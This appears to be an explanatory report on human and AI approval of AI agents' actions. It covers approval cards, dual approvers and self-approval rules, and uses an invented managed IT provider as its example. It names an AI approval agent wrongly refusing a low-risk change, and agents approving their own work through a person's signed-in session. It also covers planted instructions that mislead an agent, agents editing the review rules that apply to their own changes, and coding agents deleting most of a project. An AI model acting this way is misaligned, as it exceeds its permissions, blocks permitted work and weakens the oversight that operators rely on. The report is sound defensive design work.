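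The catalogue also warns about systems that keep track of only one "current" request. A person may press "approve" for one request just as another replaces it on the screen, so the answer applies to something they never saw. The system can prevent this by giving each request its own number and rejecting any answer that doesn't match an open request. For a similar reason, a notification on an approver's phone should open the card and have no "approve" button of its own.

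### Which fields the agent may fill

An agent's description of its own action can be wrong, so almost every field in the approval request should come from software that reads the facts directly from the systems concerned and that the agent can't alter.

| Field | Where the content comes from | Evidence that it helps approvers |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Approval system, from sign-in records | Similar to the consequence statement tested by Hossain and colleagues; gain uncertain |
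| Instruction | Approval system, word for word | Tested only together with a full log |
| Initiator | The technician's sign-in | None of the three studies tested it |
| Change | The stored action | Fewer harmful approvals with exact details |
| Reach and groups | Approval system, by looking up each target | Not tested for many clients |
| Undo | Provider's staff, in advance | Not tested |
| Tests | The system that ran them | Passing checks can mislead, as Dissanayake and colleagues found |
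| Notes | The other approver | Not tested |
| Agent's explanation | The agent | Ticks based on an agent's reasoning may raise false confidence |
| No answer | The provider's approval rule | Not tested |

The agent's explanation is still worth showing because it may contain an assumption that the approvers can check. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues particularly valued seeing such assumptions. Here, "safe to turn off" contradicts the warning at the top of the card, so the approvers can tell that the agent either didn't look at the sign-in records or didn't understand them. The card labels the explanation and puts it near the bottom so that nobody mistakes it for a finding. This order follows the rule in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* that the software's own reason for asking comes before the agent's words.

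If the provider has a second AI model summarize the request in plain language, that summary needs a label too. It may be easier to read than the table of tenants, and a tired approver will be tempted to read it instead.

Some invisible characters change the direction in which text appears, which can make a command look different from what will run. The catalogue recommends displaying these characters as codes and making people scroll to the end of a long command. A provider should treat client names the same way, because clients can often edit them.

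Trusted software can also be wrong, and a reviewer gets no hint of a problem it has missed. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitoring program behind their fourth screen on 120 harmful actions, without human reviewers. It detected 107, missed seven, and reported six as unknown. For harm that built up over several steps, it detected 86% when it had complete records and 64% when some were missing.

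That is why the card has a separate group for the two clients without records. A simpler program would count zero recorded sign-ins at Dunmore Vets and group it with the clients where nobody uses the old method. In the example, the change would do no harm there, but the approvers can't know that yet.

### Showing 38 tenants without hiding the exceptions

In an alphabetical list of 38 clients, the three that still depend on the old method would be scattered, and an approver would have to read every line carefully to find them.

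Grouping the clients by what will happen to them gives approvers less to read. They see five lines about individual clients and one expandable line about the other 33. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked for this kind of overview with detail underneath, but their preference doesn't prove that it leads to better decisions.

The review then depends on how the software groups the clients. The 33 clients are alike in that none of their mailboxes has recently used the old method, but one of them might be a veterinary hospital that takes emergencies by email, where even a small fault would be serious. The card should show what a group's clients have in common, and the provider should be able to mark some clients as special regardless of their sign-in records.

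Approvers would soon start skimming the marks if too many clients had one. If the provider had ten separate reasons for marking a client, and each applied to 5% of clients independently, about 40% of clients (15 out of 38) would have at least one mark. Two or three reasons that could change the decision are enough, such as a contract that forbids the change or another large change planned for the same day.

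Some providers may want to require approvers to open a few randomly chosen clients from the large group. This helps catch a fault that affects most of the group, but it will usually miss a single mistake. If the software has put one client in the wrong group, opening two of the 33 finds it about 6% of the time.

Approvers need to see what kind of object an action affects, as well as how many. At Atlassian, "883 items" could have meant apps or entire sites. The card for the mail change shows "mailboxes". If the agent had mistakenly supplied tenant identifiers, the same field would show "38 tenants", and the approvers would have a chance to notice the error.

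### Taking single clients out of the batch

An approver who is worried about three clients shouldn't have to refuse the change for all 38. The middle button on the card lets the approver untick tenants and send the rest back as a new request. Removing the three clients that still use the old method leaves 35 tenants and 3,794 mailboxes. Both approvers then have to decide again, on the new request.

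Excluding individual mailboxes is often better than excluding whole clients. If the approvers exclude only the 212 mailboxes that would stop working, another 114 mailboxes at the same three clients still get the safer setting. The provider then has to maintain two settings in one office, which is tolerable for a few weeks while someone replaces the scanners.

The button should only let an approver remove things from the request. An approver who adds a client or changes the setting has written part of the request, so somebody else should review it. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets an approver edit an action's details before approving it. This is convenient with one approver, but two approvers could end up agreeing to different versions.

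Removing a client can itself cause harm, as when a payroll run leaves out a company, so the card should show the consequences for each removed client. With the mail change, approvers might remove every awkward client, and if nobody returns to them, Alder Dental might keep the weak sign-in method for years. Each removed client should go onto a list with a named person and a date.

### What a client's approver may see

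The full approval card is only for the provider's staff because it names clients throughout the batch. It also shows which of them still use a weak sign-in method, which would be very useful to an attacker.

If the provider asks Alder Dental to approve its own part of the change, the practice should get a card about Alder Dental alone. It would show the setting before and after, the 112 mailboxes, and the names of the 74 that will stop working. It would give the date, the undo steps, a person to call, and what happens if nobody replies. Somebody at the practice may recognise the scanner's address among the 74.

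The provider should build this card from the one client's data. Blacking out the other clients' names on a full card is risky because they can appear in unexpected places. The mail engineer's note mentions Dunmore Vets and Elm Books, and the agent's explanation might mention any client whose records it has read. Each note should therefore be linked to one client where possible, and general notes and the agent's explanation should stay off the client's card unless a person has checked them.

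The card can usually mention that other clients are getting the same change, but it shouldn't include how many. This reveals very little, and it lets the practice know it hasn't been singled out. Comparisons can reveal more than they seem to. A practice that reads "Unlike our other clients, you still use this method" learns that every other client has stopped using it. If the provider is known to serve only one other dental practice in town, the reader can work out whose settings those are. The practice's own figures are enough, such as "74 of your 112 mailboxes use this method."

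The provider's staff may not all be allowed to see every client's information. A bank's contract might limit access to a few named employees, and the service manager might not be one of them. If the request hid the bank's line, the manager would be asked to approve something they couldn't see. The provider should choose an approver who has access, or put the bank in a separate request. Client names should also stay out of notifications, which other people can read on a locked phone.

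## Whether a second approver catches more mistakes

A second approver adds protection only against mistakes that the first one misses. If the mail engineer and the service manager tend to overlook the same problems, the second approval adds little.

### The arithmetic of two approvals

Suppose each approver has the same chance, p, of approving a harmful request. Their misses may also be correlated. The correlation, r, is 0 if the engineer's misses have no connection with the manager's, and 1 if they always miss the same requests. When the engineer has missed a problem, the manager's chance of missing it too is p + r(1 − p). The chance that both miss it is therefore:

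```
p × (p + r(1 − p))  =  p² + r·p(1 − p)
```

In most rows of the table, p is 24.2%, the share of harmful requests that people approved with the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

| Approvers | Each one misses | Correlation | Harmful requests that pass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 24.2% | – | 24.2% |
| Two, independent | 24.2% | 0 | 5.9% |
| Two, partly alike | 24.2% | 0.5 | 15.0% |
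| Two, exactly alike | 24.2% | 1 | 24.2% |
| Two, each less careful | 40% | 0.5 | 28.0% |

The last row shows what happens when people check less carefully because they know a colleague will check too. If that raises each approver's miss rate to 40%, the pair misses more mistakes than one careful person. At a correlation of 0.5, the second approver stops helping once each approver misses about 36% of mistakes.

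These figures are only illustrations, because the study tested people one at a time and so gives no estimate of r.

At a provider, much of the correlation between approvers' mistakes would come from reading the same approval card. Suppose that for 15% of harmful requests the card contains nothing that reveals the problem, perhaps because a client's sign-in log is incomplete, so no approver can catch them. If one approver misses 24.2% of all harmful requests, two working independently would miss 16.0%, and three would miss 15.1%. Fixing the log would let approvers catch far more harmful requests than adding a third approver would.

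A second approver also refuses some harmless requests. People in the same study approved 85.8% of the harmless requests, so two independent approvers would both approve only 73.6%. If 2 requests in 100 are harmful, the second approver wrongly blocks about 33 harmless requests for each extra harmful one stopped. That may be acceptable for changes to 38 clients, but it is far too many for password resets. Real approvers would probably refuse fewer harmless requests than the volunteers, since they can call the technician and ask.

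### Experiments on people who share a check

Two people are not necessarily better than one at resisting a computer's bad advice. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone, all using an automated aid. The crews were as likely as the individuals to follow the aid's wrong instructions and to miss events it failed to announce.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. In it, 144 students operated a flight simulation, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. The aid gave six wrong instructions, and each time the instruments showed that it was wrong. The students knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid wasn't. On average they still followed 3.25 of the six, and having a partner made no measurable difference.

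This is discouraging, because an agent's approvers also see a computer's recommendation. But the co-pilot had to do multiplication problems at the same time, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A service manager who can refuse a request has more power to stop a mistake than the co-pilot had.

In another experiment in the NASA report, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of six events that it failed to announce, while students who had only the instruments missed 0.18. Approvers who come to rely on the warnings at the top of an approval card may likewise stop looking for problems that the card doesn't flag.

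Pairs may underperform partly because of social loafing, the tendency to make less effort on a shared task than on the same task alone. In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated process while doing other work. Those who shared the monitoring with a partner and expected only a team evaluation made fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures. Even the two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. Partners who expected feedback on their own performance each did about as well as people working alone, and together they did better than one person.

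Sharing a check with someone else doesn't always make people careless. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search simulated mammograms for the letter E, which appeared in only a tenth of the images. In one experiment, participants believed that a partner was inspecting the same images, but neither could see the other's marks. In the other, participants who went second saw marks they believed were a partner's. Cymek had scripted these marks to be correct for the first three quarters of the session and then to miss every target.

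| | Targets found alone | Targets found by a pair | False alarms alone | False alarms by a pair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Partner's marks hidden | 39.8% | 70.9% | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Partner's marks visible | 35.7% | 67.3% | 1.6 | 4.3 |

False alarms are per 320 images, and the lower row covers targets from the final quarter, when the scripted partner missed everything. In both experiments, pairs found far more targets than individuals but also raised more false alarms. With the marks hidden, pairs found more than the 64% expected from two people whose misses are independent and who each find targets at the solo rate. The two members' misses were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.07 if the formula above is adapted to two different miss rates.

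That is close to the best case in the first table, but approvers probably won't match it. The partners worked separately, and Cymek combined their results afterwards. The task was also different, because inspectors can each overlook a letter by chance, while two approvers who read the same incomplete card will overlook the same client.

People can also pay less attention without appearing to. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to find defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others worked on boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked first. The robot's marks were reliable until the last part of the session, when they left out five defects. Students with the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone. Both groups uncovered almost all of each board, and neither rushed.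 The researchers suspect that students with the robot looked at everything but paid less attention to what they saw. An approver could likewise open every tenant on the card and scroll to the end without paying close attention.

### Two nurses and one dose

There is also evidence from ordinary work, because many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2020), observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these, and nurses nearly always did one. But only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases, one nurse shared information that could influence the other, which is a bit like the engineer telling the manager that the mail change looks fine.

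The required double checks were not clearly linked to fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower, with an interval from 5% to 46% lower.

One possible reason is that a nurse who asks for a second opinion has a particular doubt, so the colleague knows what to look at. But this was an observational study, and nurses who ask for extra checks may be more careful anyway. Nurses also skipped or cut short only 231 of the required checks, which left few doses for comparison. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

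Other hospital research is inconclusive. Koyama and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies, three of them of good quality. Of those three, one linked double-checking with fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. The reviewers found too little evidence to say whether double-checking works. In a randomised simulation, reported in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) found that pairs of nurses caught more errors than single nurses but still missed many.

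Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip the second check and how hospitals have tried to prevent this. The reasons include interruptions, heavy workloads, a lack of available second nurses, and a belief that the risk is low. Zhao and colleagues also note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. A provider could create the same problem by pairing its head of engineering with a new technician as approvers.

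The main lesson for a provider is that it is much easier to get two signatures on every request than two separate checks. None of these experiments or hospital studies tested two people approving an AI agent's request, so their numbers don't apply directly.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when people have to approve things too often. Most of the evidence for it among users of AI agents comes from coding agents, which usually ask one person for permission.

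*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Some reports describe damage, and others describe security flaws. Inadequate user review was among the causes in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 cases the agent's actions went through without a real review, typically because the user had switched on a setting, often called "YOLO mode", that lets the agent act without asking. In 31 cases the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. Some reports belong to both groups.

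The researchers also describe how strict rules can backfire. One user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. People rarely publish reports of approvals that go well, so these counts can't show how often a careless approval leads to harm.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle an agent's requests, through 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because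 people were judging themselves.

The same survey gives more support to dual approval of rare, serious actions. About 77% of respondents said they look more closely when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. A request that affects 38 clients should get that extra attention if such requests are infrequent.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect approver would approve 98% of requests if 98% were harmless.

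The invented provider can estimate when its approvers might tire. If two people each spend five minutes on every request, five requests a week take 50 minutes in total. If the rule covered all 400 changes that the agent might make in a week, the reviews would take nearly 67 hours, and the approvers would almost certainly start to skim.

### What might keep approvers careful

Individual feedback has the most direct experimental support. In Cymek's 2018 experiments, pairs outperformed people working alone only when each person expected feedback on their own performance. The provider can offer such feedback with little effort by keeping a separate record of each approver's approvals, refusals and what later went wrong, and reviewing it with them. The experiments involved monitoring a machine, so the effect on approvers may be smaller.

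Review times and refusal counts in such a record are easy to misread. An approval four seconds after the card opens is good evidence that nobody read it, but a long review is weak evidence of careful checking, since the students with the robot partner also took their time. The number of refusals is also an unreliable measure. If 2% of requests are harmful, there is a 36% chance that a run of 50 includes none, so an approver who has refused nothing may not have seen a harmful request. Setting a target for refusals would only encourage people to invent objections.

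There is also some evidence that training helps. In Skitka's experiment with crews, students who were taught about common errors people make with automated aids followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. This training did not help them notice events that the aid failed to announce. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no clear difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen. A box on the approval card marked "I have checked this request" would probably make little difference either.

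The case for sending approvers fewer requests is only partly based on evidence. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that sets an agent's changes aside so that the user can review them together at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, 99% of the time, and interrupted the user less. People probably read the remaining requests more carefully, but this result doesn't show that they do.

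How the provider cuts the number of requests also matters. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action did. Cymek points out that people often miss things they rarely find. The provider should therefore stop sending approvers the kinds of requests that are almost always harmless, so that harmful ones make up a larger share of those that remain.

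The evidence for independent review is mixed. When Cymek's inspectors could see a partner's marks, those who went second spent less time on each image than those who went first (7.0 seconds versus 8.9), but pairs found about as many targets as when the marks were hidden. Still, hiding the engineer's decision, as the provider's approval card does, takes almost no effort. It is better to build this into the system than to rely on the approvers, because the nurses almost never checked independently when the choice was left to them.

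Two approvers should be less likely to miss the same mistakes if they answer different questions. For example, the engineer could answer "Which mailboxes will stop working?" while the manager answers "Can the help desk cope, and does any client's contract forbid this?" The case for this rests mainly on reasoning, with indirect support from earlier research, cited by Cymek, which found that people loaf more when their contributions duplicate each other.

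Both approvers should still answer the question about broken mailboxes, and each should have one further question of their own. If only the engineer looks for broken mailboxes, the chance of missing them is the same as with a single approver.

The case for planted test requests also rests on reasoning, by analogy with airport luggage screening. Cymek describes how X-ray systems insert fake threats into images of luggage, so that screeners see threats more often and become better at finding real ones. A provider could plant a request that looks ordinary but contains a fault an attentive reader would notice, such as a change to 38 tenants when the technician's instruction covers only one client. This would test approvers' judgement, whereas AWS's test requests only check whether they respond. The approval system must never pass a planted request to the executor, even if both people approve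 it. It should also reveal the test as soon as both have decided, before anyone calls a client about it.

The provider could also use planted requests to estimate its own miss rate, p, and correlation, r. Suppose that after 40 tests the engineer and the manager have each missed ten, including six that both missed. Each has a miss rate of 25%, and the formula gives a correlation of about 0.47. If their misses were independent, they would share only two or three. At one test every two weeks, though, 40 tests would take about a year and a half.

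A provider can spot a serious problem with an approver after only a few tests. An approver who normally passes three quarters of the tests has less than a 2% chance of failing three in a row, so three straight failures are a good reason to talk to the approver. Too many tests would add to the fatigue they are meant to measure, and approvers may resent them if managers use the results to punish people.

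### Why a careless second approver can still stop a thief

The best argument for dual approval is that it protects against a compromised approver account, even if it catches few honest mistakes. Suppose an attacker steals the mail engineer's account and plants instructions that lead the agent to propose a harmful change. The attacker could approve that change alone under a one-approval rule, but a two-approval rule would also require the service manager to agree. Even a manager who misses 40% of harmful requests would stop 60% of such attacks.

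The second approval also delays the attacker. A request made at 3 a.m. has to wait until the manager is awake, and by then the engineer may have noticed that something is wrong. If the manager approves everything without reading it, this delay is almost the only protection left.

The joint-miss formula also applies to stolen accounts. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing each approver's account in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. The thefts probably aren't independent, because one convincing fake sign-in page could fool both people. With a correlation of 0.3, the chance of losing both is about 1.7%, a third of the risk with a single account.

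A provider could get part of this protection without a second approver by giving one approver a signing key on a security device, which is much harder to steal than a password. But the key doesn't help if its owner is dishonest, or if a planted instruction has fooled both the owner and the agent, because then only another person can refuse the action.

This argument justifies a second approver for actions that could seriously harm many clients, even if planted tests show that the second approver rarely catches an honest mistake. The provider should then rely on better cards, trial runs and waves to catch mistakes, since a third person reading the same card would add very little.

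## Keeping an agent from approving its own output

A second approval protects clients only if it comes from someone who didn't produce the request. Self-approval occurs when the party that produced a request also approves it, directly or through an account or agent it directs. This is usually easy to spot among people, because the same name appears twice, but harder with agents, because one technician can direct several, each with its own account.

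### Three forms of self-approval

In the simplest form of self-approval, one account both requests and approves an action. At the invented provider, the agent's account would submit the mail change and then approve it. A system can block this by comparing the requester's account name with the approver's.

A person can also approve what their own agent produced. Suppose R. Osei, the technician who told the agent to clean up old sign-in methods, approves the agent's list of 38 tenants. The log records two different accounts, so comparing names doesn't reveal the problem. Osei's review has some value, because Osei knows what the instruction meant. But if Osei wrote it believing that nobody uses the old method any more, Osei will probably still believe that when reading the list. A dishonest technician could also have the agent request something harmful and then approve it.

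In the third form, a second agent approves the request but takes its instructions from the first agent or from the same person. Osei might run a review agent to check the mail agent's work, or the mail agent might create a sub-agent and ask it to approve the request. The accounts and keys are all different in both cases, so checks for distinct people and keys, like those in EP-QUORUM, are not enough on their own.

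One rule covers all three forms: trace each request back to its initiator, and exclude everyone and everything on that chain from the approvers.

```
who_cannot_approve(request):
    start with the account that submitted the request
    add whoever instructed it, and whoever instructed them,
        back to the person who started the work
    add anyone who put something into the request on the way
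    add every other account that these people hold
    add every agent that anyone on the list directs

    if the chain does not end with a named person: REFUSE the request
```

For the mail change, the rule gives this result:

| Who | Part in the request | Can approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| R. Osei, technician | Gave the instruction | No |
| Mail agent | Prepared and submitted the request | No |
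| Sub-agent | Read sign-in records for the mail agent | No |
| Osei's review agent | None, but Osei directs it | No |
| Mail engineer | None | Yes |
| Service manager | None | Yes |

The engineer's note about missing records doesn't put the engineer on the chain, because it adds nothing to the action. If the engineer told the agent to include three more tenants, the engineer would have helped write the new request and couldn't approve it.

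It is sometimes harder to trace who initiated a change. If the agent runs on a schedule, the initiator is whoever created the schedule or last changed it. If the service manager asked Osei for the clean-up in a meeting, no system will have a record of the request. The approval card could ask each approver, "Did you ask for this change?" This wouldn't prevent an approver from lying, but it would keep a record of the answer.

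The person who wrote the agent's general instructions is a more debatable case. If the mail engineer wrote them, a strict reading would bar the engineer from approving any of the agent's requests, and the provider would lose the approver most likely to think of the scanners. It seems better to exclude the engineer only when the instructions called for this particular change, and to have a colleague review the instructions.

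The rule also makes approvers harder to find. If Osei is one of three eligible approvers, excluding Osei leaves two, and the request has to wait whenever either is away. The provider therefore needs a fourth eligible person.

### GitHub's rule and Stripe's rule

Software teams use GitHub to store code and review each other's changes. A developer can ask Copilot, GitHub's AI agent, to write a change. Copilot submits it as a pull request, a proposal for others to review before it joins the main code. If the team requires approvals, the developer's own approval of that pull request doesn't count and another reviewer must approve it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. The developer can still click "approve", according to an earlier version of these instructions.

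Stripe doesn't let users approve their own requests, but it treats an agent's key as "an independent actor from the administrator of the account". If an account has only one user, that person can set up two-party approval only for requests made with agents' keys. They can then approve a refund that their own agent requested.

GitHub's rule treats the person and the agent as one party and requires someone else. Stripe's rule only keeps the agent from acting alone.

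| What goes wrong | GitHub's rule | Stripe's rule, with one administrator |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a good instruction | A colleague may notice | The administrator may notice |
| Planted text misleads the agent | A colleague may notice | The administrator may notice |
| The person gives a bad instruction | A colleague may notice | Nobody else reviews it |
| The person is dishonest, or a thief has their account | A colleague must also agree | One person can do everything |

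Stripe's rule is enough for a one-person business that wants to check its agent's payments, because the business has no second person to ask and the owner bears most of the cost of a mistake. A larger company using Stripe can get closer to GitHub's rule by choosing reviewers who don't direct the agent, but the company itself has to keep the list of reviewers accurate.

The hypothetical provider needs a rule like GitHub's because Osei's mistakes would harm its clients. It also needs two approvers besides Osei, and GitHub's rule alone guarantees only one.

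Reviewers on GitHub can ask Copilot for changes in a comment or add code to its pull request themselves. A reviewer who asks for a new feature in a comment and then approves the result has approved their own idea. The chain rule would require someone else to approve that feature.

### Where to enforce the rule

The service that changes a request from pending to approved has to enforce the rule. If the provider only hides the "approve" button on Osei's screen, Osei or an agent could still send the approval with a script. An instruction to the agent never to approve its own requests is even weaker, because the agent may misread it or follow planted text that contradicts it.

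*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces a similar rule on the documents agents may use, such as company policies. In its governed mode, each new document starts as a draft, and agents can't use it until a reviewer other than the author publishes it. Even a reviewer with full rights can't publish a version they wrote. The check runs in the interface that changes a document's status, which is the right place for it because a faulty or altered screen can't bypass it there.

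At the invented provider, the approval system would check the chain whenever it records an approval, and the executor would check it again before running the command.

ContextNest's rule compares only the author with the approver, typically by email address. If an agent wrote a document under its own account and Osei published it, the two would differ and the rule would allow it. The rule therefore blocks the simplest form of self-approval but not the other two. Sulpovar and colleagues leave agent identity to future work. By default, the rule is also off and new documents get approval automatically. The paper's two experiments measure how agents retrieve documents, so they don't show how well the rule works.

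For the mail change too, if the agent could publish the provider's guide to sign-in settings, the mail engineer might check the agent's request against a page that the agent wrote.

### Separate accounts for agents

To trace the chain, the approval system needs accurate records of who did what. If the agent works under Osei's account, reviewers can't tell from the log which requests Osei made and which came from the agent. Each agent needs its own account, linked to a named person who is responsible for it. The software that starts the agent should record the initiator from Osei's sign-in, without relying on the agent to report it. It should also record which agent created each sub-agent.

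If an administrator gives an agent an ordinary Stripe key instead of one tagged for agents, a rule limited to agents' keys won't apply to the agent's requests.

An agent must never have an approver's password, signing key or signed-in session. Suppose the mail engineer lets an agent use a browser where the engineer is signed in to the approval system. The agent could open the request and approve it, and the log would show the engineer's name. This could happen without an attack, because an agent told to finish the mail change might treat approval as one more step. Intune's ban on approvals by applications might not prevent this, since the click would come from a person's session.

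Approvers should use a device that no agent can operate, and unlock their signing key with a fingerprint or PIN for each approval. Emailed codes are less safe because an agent with access to staff mailboxes could read them.

### When Copilot's approval counts

Separate accounts make it possible to tell agents from people. The provider still has to decide whether an agent outside the chain may approve an action.

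In September 2026, GitHub began a public preview that lets Copilot approve pull requests. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. This assessment doesn't count towards the required approvals. An administrator can let Copilot submit an approval that does count, but the setting is off by default. Administrators can also forbid these approvals across an enterprise or organisation, or limit them to certain files. If someone adds code after Copilot has approved, GitHub cancels the approval, as it does for a human reviewer.

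Neither the announcement nor GitHub's instructions for Copilot reviews exclude changes that Copilot wrote, and in August GitHub (2026) had extended full Copilot reviews to pull requests from Copilot's own cloud agent. A team that turns on the new setting should assume that Copilot can approve its own work until the team's own test shows otherwise. Under GitHub's older rule, a developer who asks Copilot for a change can't supply the one required approval. If Copilot can supply it, the preview could weaken that rule, because no other person would have to approve the change.

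Copilot also takes its review instructions from the proposed version of the code, including any edits to those instructions. GitHub does this so that developers can test new instructions before adopting them. But whoever writes a change, including an agent, can then influence how Copilot reviews it, for instance by adding an instruction to ignore a certain folder. Administrators can reduce the risk by leaving the instruction files off the list of files Copilot may approve.

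Another coding tool, Cursor, has agents that approve other agents' work. In *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, a user named Reid_Greer reported that Cursor's Approval Agent had refused a low-risk change written by its Cloud Agent because an automated check had passed without leaving the expected comment. Cursor treated the refusal as a fault and changed the product so that clean changes from the Cloud Agent could be approved automatically.

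Automatic approval may be reasonable for a small change to a program's documentation, because the change is easy to reverse and doesn't affect anyone's mail.

### The case for an AI approver

GitHub says an AI review by Copilot usually takes less than 30 seconds. At 30 seconds each, an AI approver would take a little over three hours to review the 400 changes that the invented agent might make in a week, compared with nearly 67 hours of staff time for two people. The three-hour figure is only a rough guide, because a change to mail settings isn't the same as a change to code.

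An AI approver also doesn't get tired. It can open the last of 38 tenants on a list as readily as the first, and it is available at 3 a.m. It can apply the same checks to every request, but if it overlooks scanners in one request, it will probably overlook them in the next.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes. This works best if the agents make different mistakes, but research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI models often make the same ones.

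### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

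Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. A grader tended to overrate weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct if it had made the same mistake. Approving an agent's action is similar to grading an answer. If the mail agent assumes that a mailbox without recorded sign-ins is unused, an approver that makes the same assumption will see nothing wrong.

Adding more models doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

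```
independent votes  =  k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

k = number of models      r = average correlation of their errors

nine models:  9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)  =  about 2.2
two models:   2 / (1 + 1 × 0.39)  =  about 1.4
```

On the main test, the nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

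On these figures, a second AI approver still has some value. The average model was wrong on 32% of items, and two such models whose errors had a correlation of 0.39 would both be wrong on about 19%, compared with 11% if their errors were independent.

Kohli also estimated the number of independent votes for human annotators on the same kinds of questions at between 4.0 and 5.8, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. That suggests people differ more in their mistakes. But the comparison may favour people, because the correct answers were themselves a majority vote of 100 people and many of the questions were ambiguous.

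In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A lone dissenting model may therefore have spotted a real error that a majority vote would ignore. This is another argument for letting one refusal stop a request, though with 15 reviewers that rule would also block a great many harmless requests.

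A provider might try to avoid shared mistakes by choosing an approver from a different company than the agent's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this idea with 15 models whose weights anyone can download. They had pairs of models judge the same true or false claims, and counted how often both accepted a false one. Their formula is the joint-miss formula with a separate miss rate for each approver:

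```
both accept a false claim  =  p₁p₂ + r × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )
```

For example, if one reviewer misses 10% of false claims and the other misses 5%, 0.5% will get past both if their errors are independent, and 5% if they overlap completely.

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but only reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. These figures come from one method of reading the models' internal activity, and mixed pairs did slightly worse with another method. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models matters a great deal. A provider should give the reviewer's accuracy priority over whether it comes from a different company.

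Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that a provider could run without knowing the right answers. The provider asks a model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If an AI reviewer accepts both "this mailbox has used the old method in the past 90 days" and "this mailbox has not used the old method in the past 90 days", it must be wrong about one of them. The check doesn't catch a reviewer whose answers are consistent but wrong, which is the more dangerous kind.

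None of these four studies tested approvals of administrative actions, and the models in the first two are older than today's best. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which should help more than anything else. But if the pattern Kim and colleagues found still holds, the mistakes that remain may be even more alike.

### Models that prefer their own work

A model may also favour its own work even when it could recognise something better. This bias is hard to measure because a good model's own answer may actually be the better one. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore compared answers of about equal quality, using pairs that two other models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other out of ten. They measured how much more often each of 20 models chose its own answer than a baseline would predict.

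More capable models were often no fairer, and some of the best at telling good answers from bad still favoured their own. Having a model compare answers on one criterion at a time, instead of overall, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The method relies on AI scores to decide which answers are equally good. When three human experts grouped deliberately difficult examples by quality, their groupings matched the method's on 79.8% of pairs.

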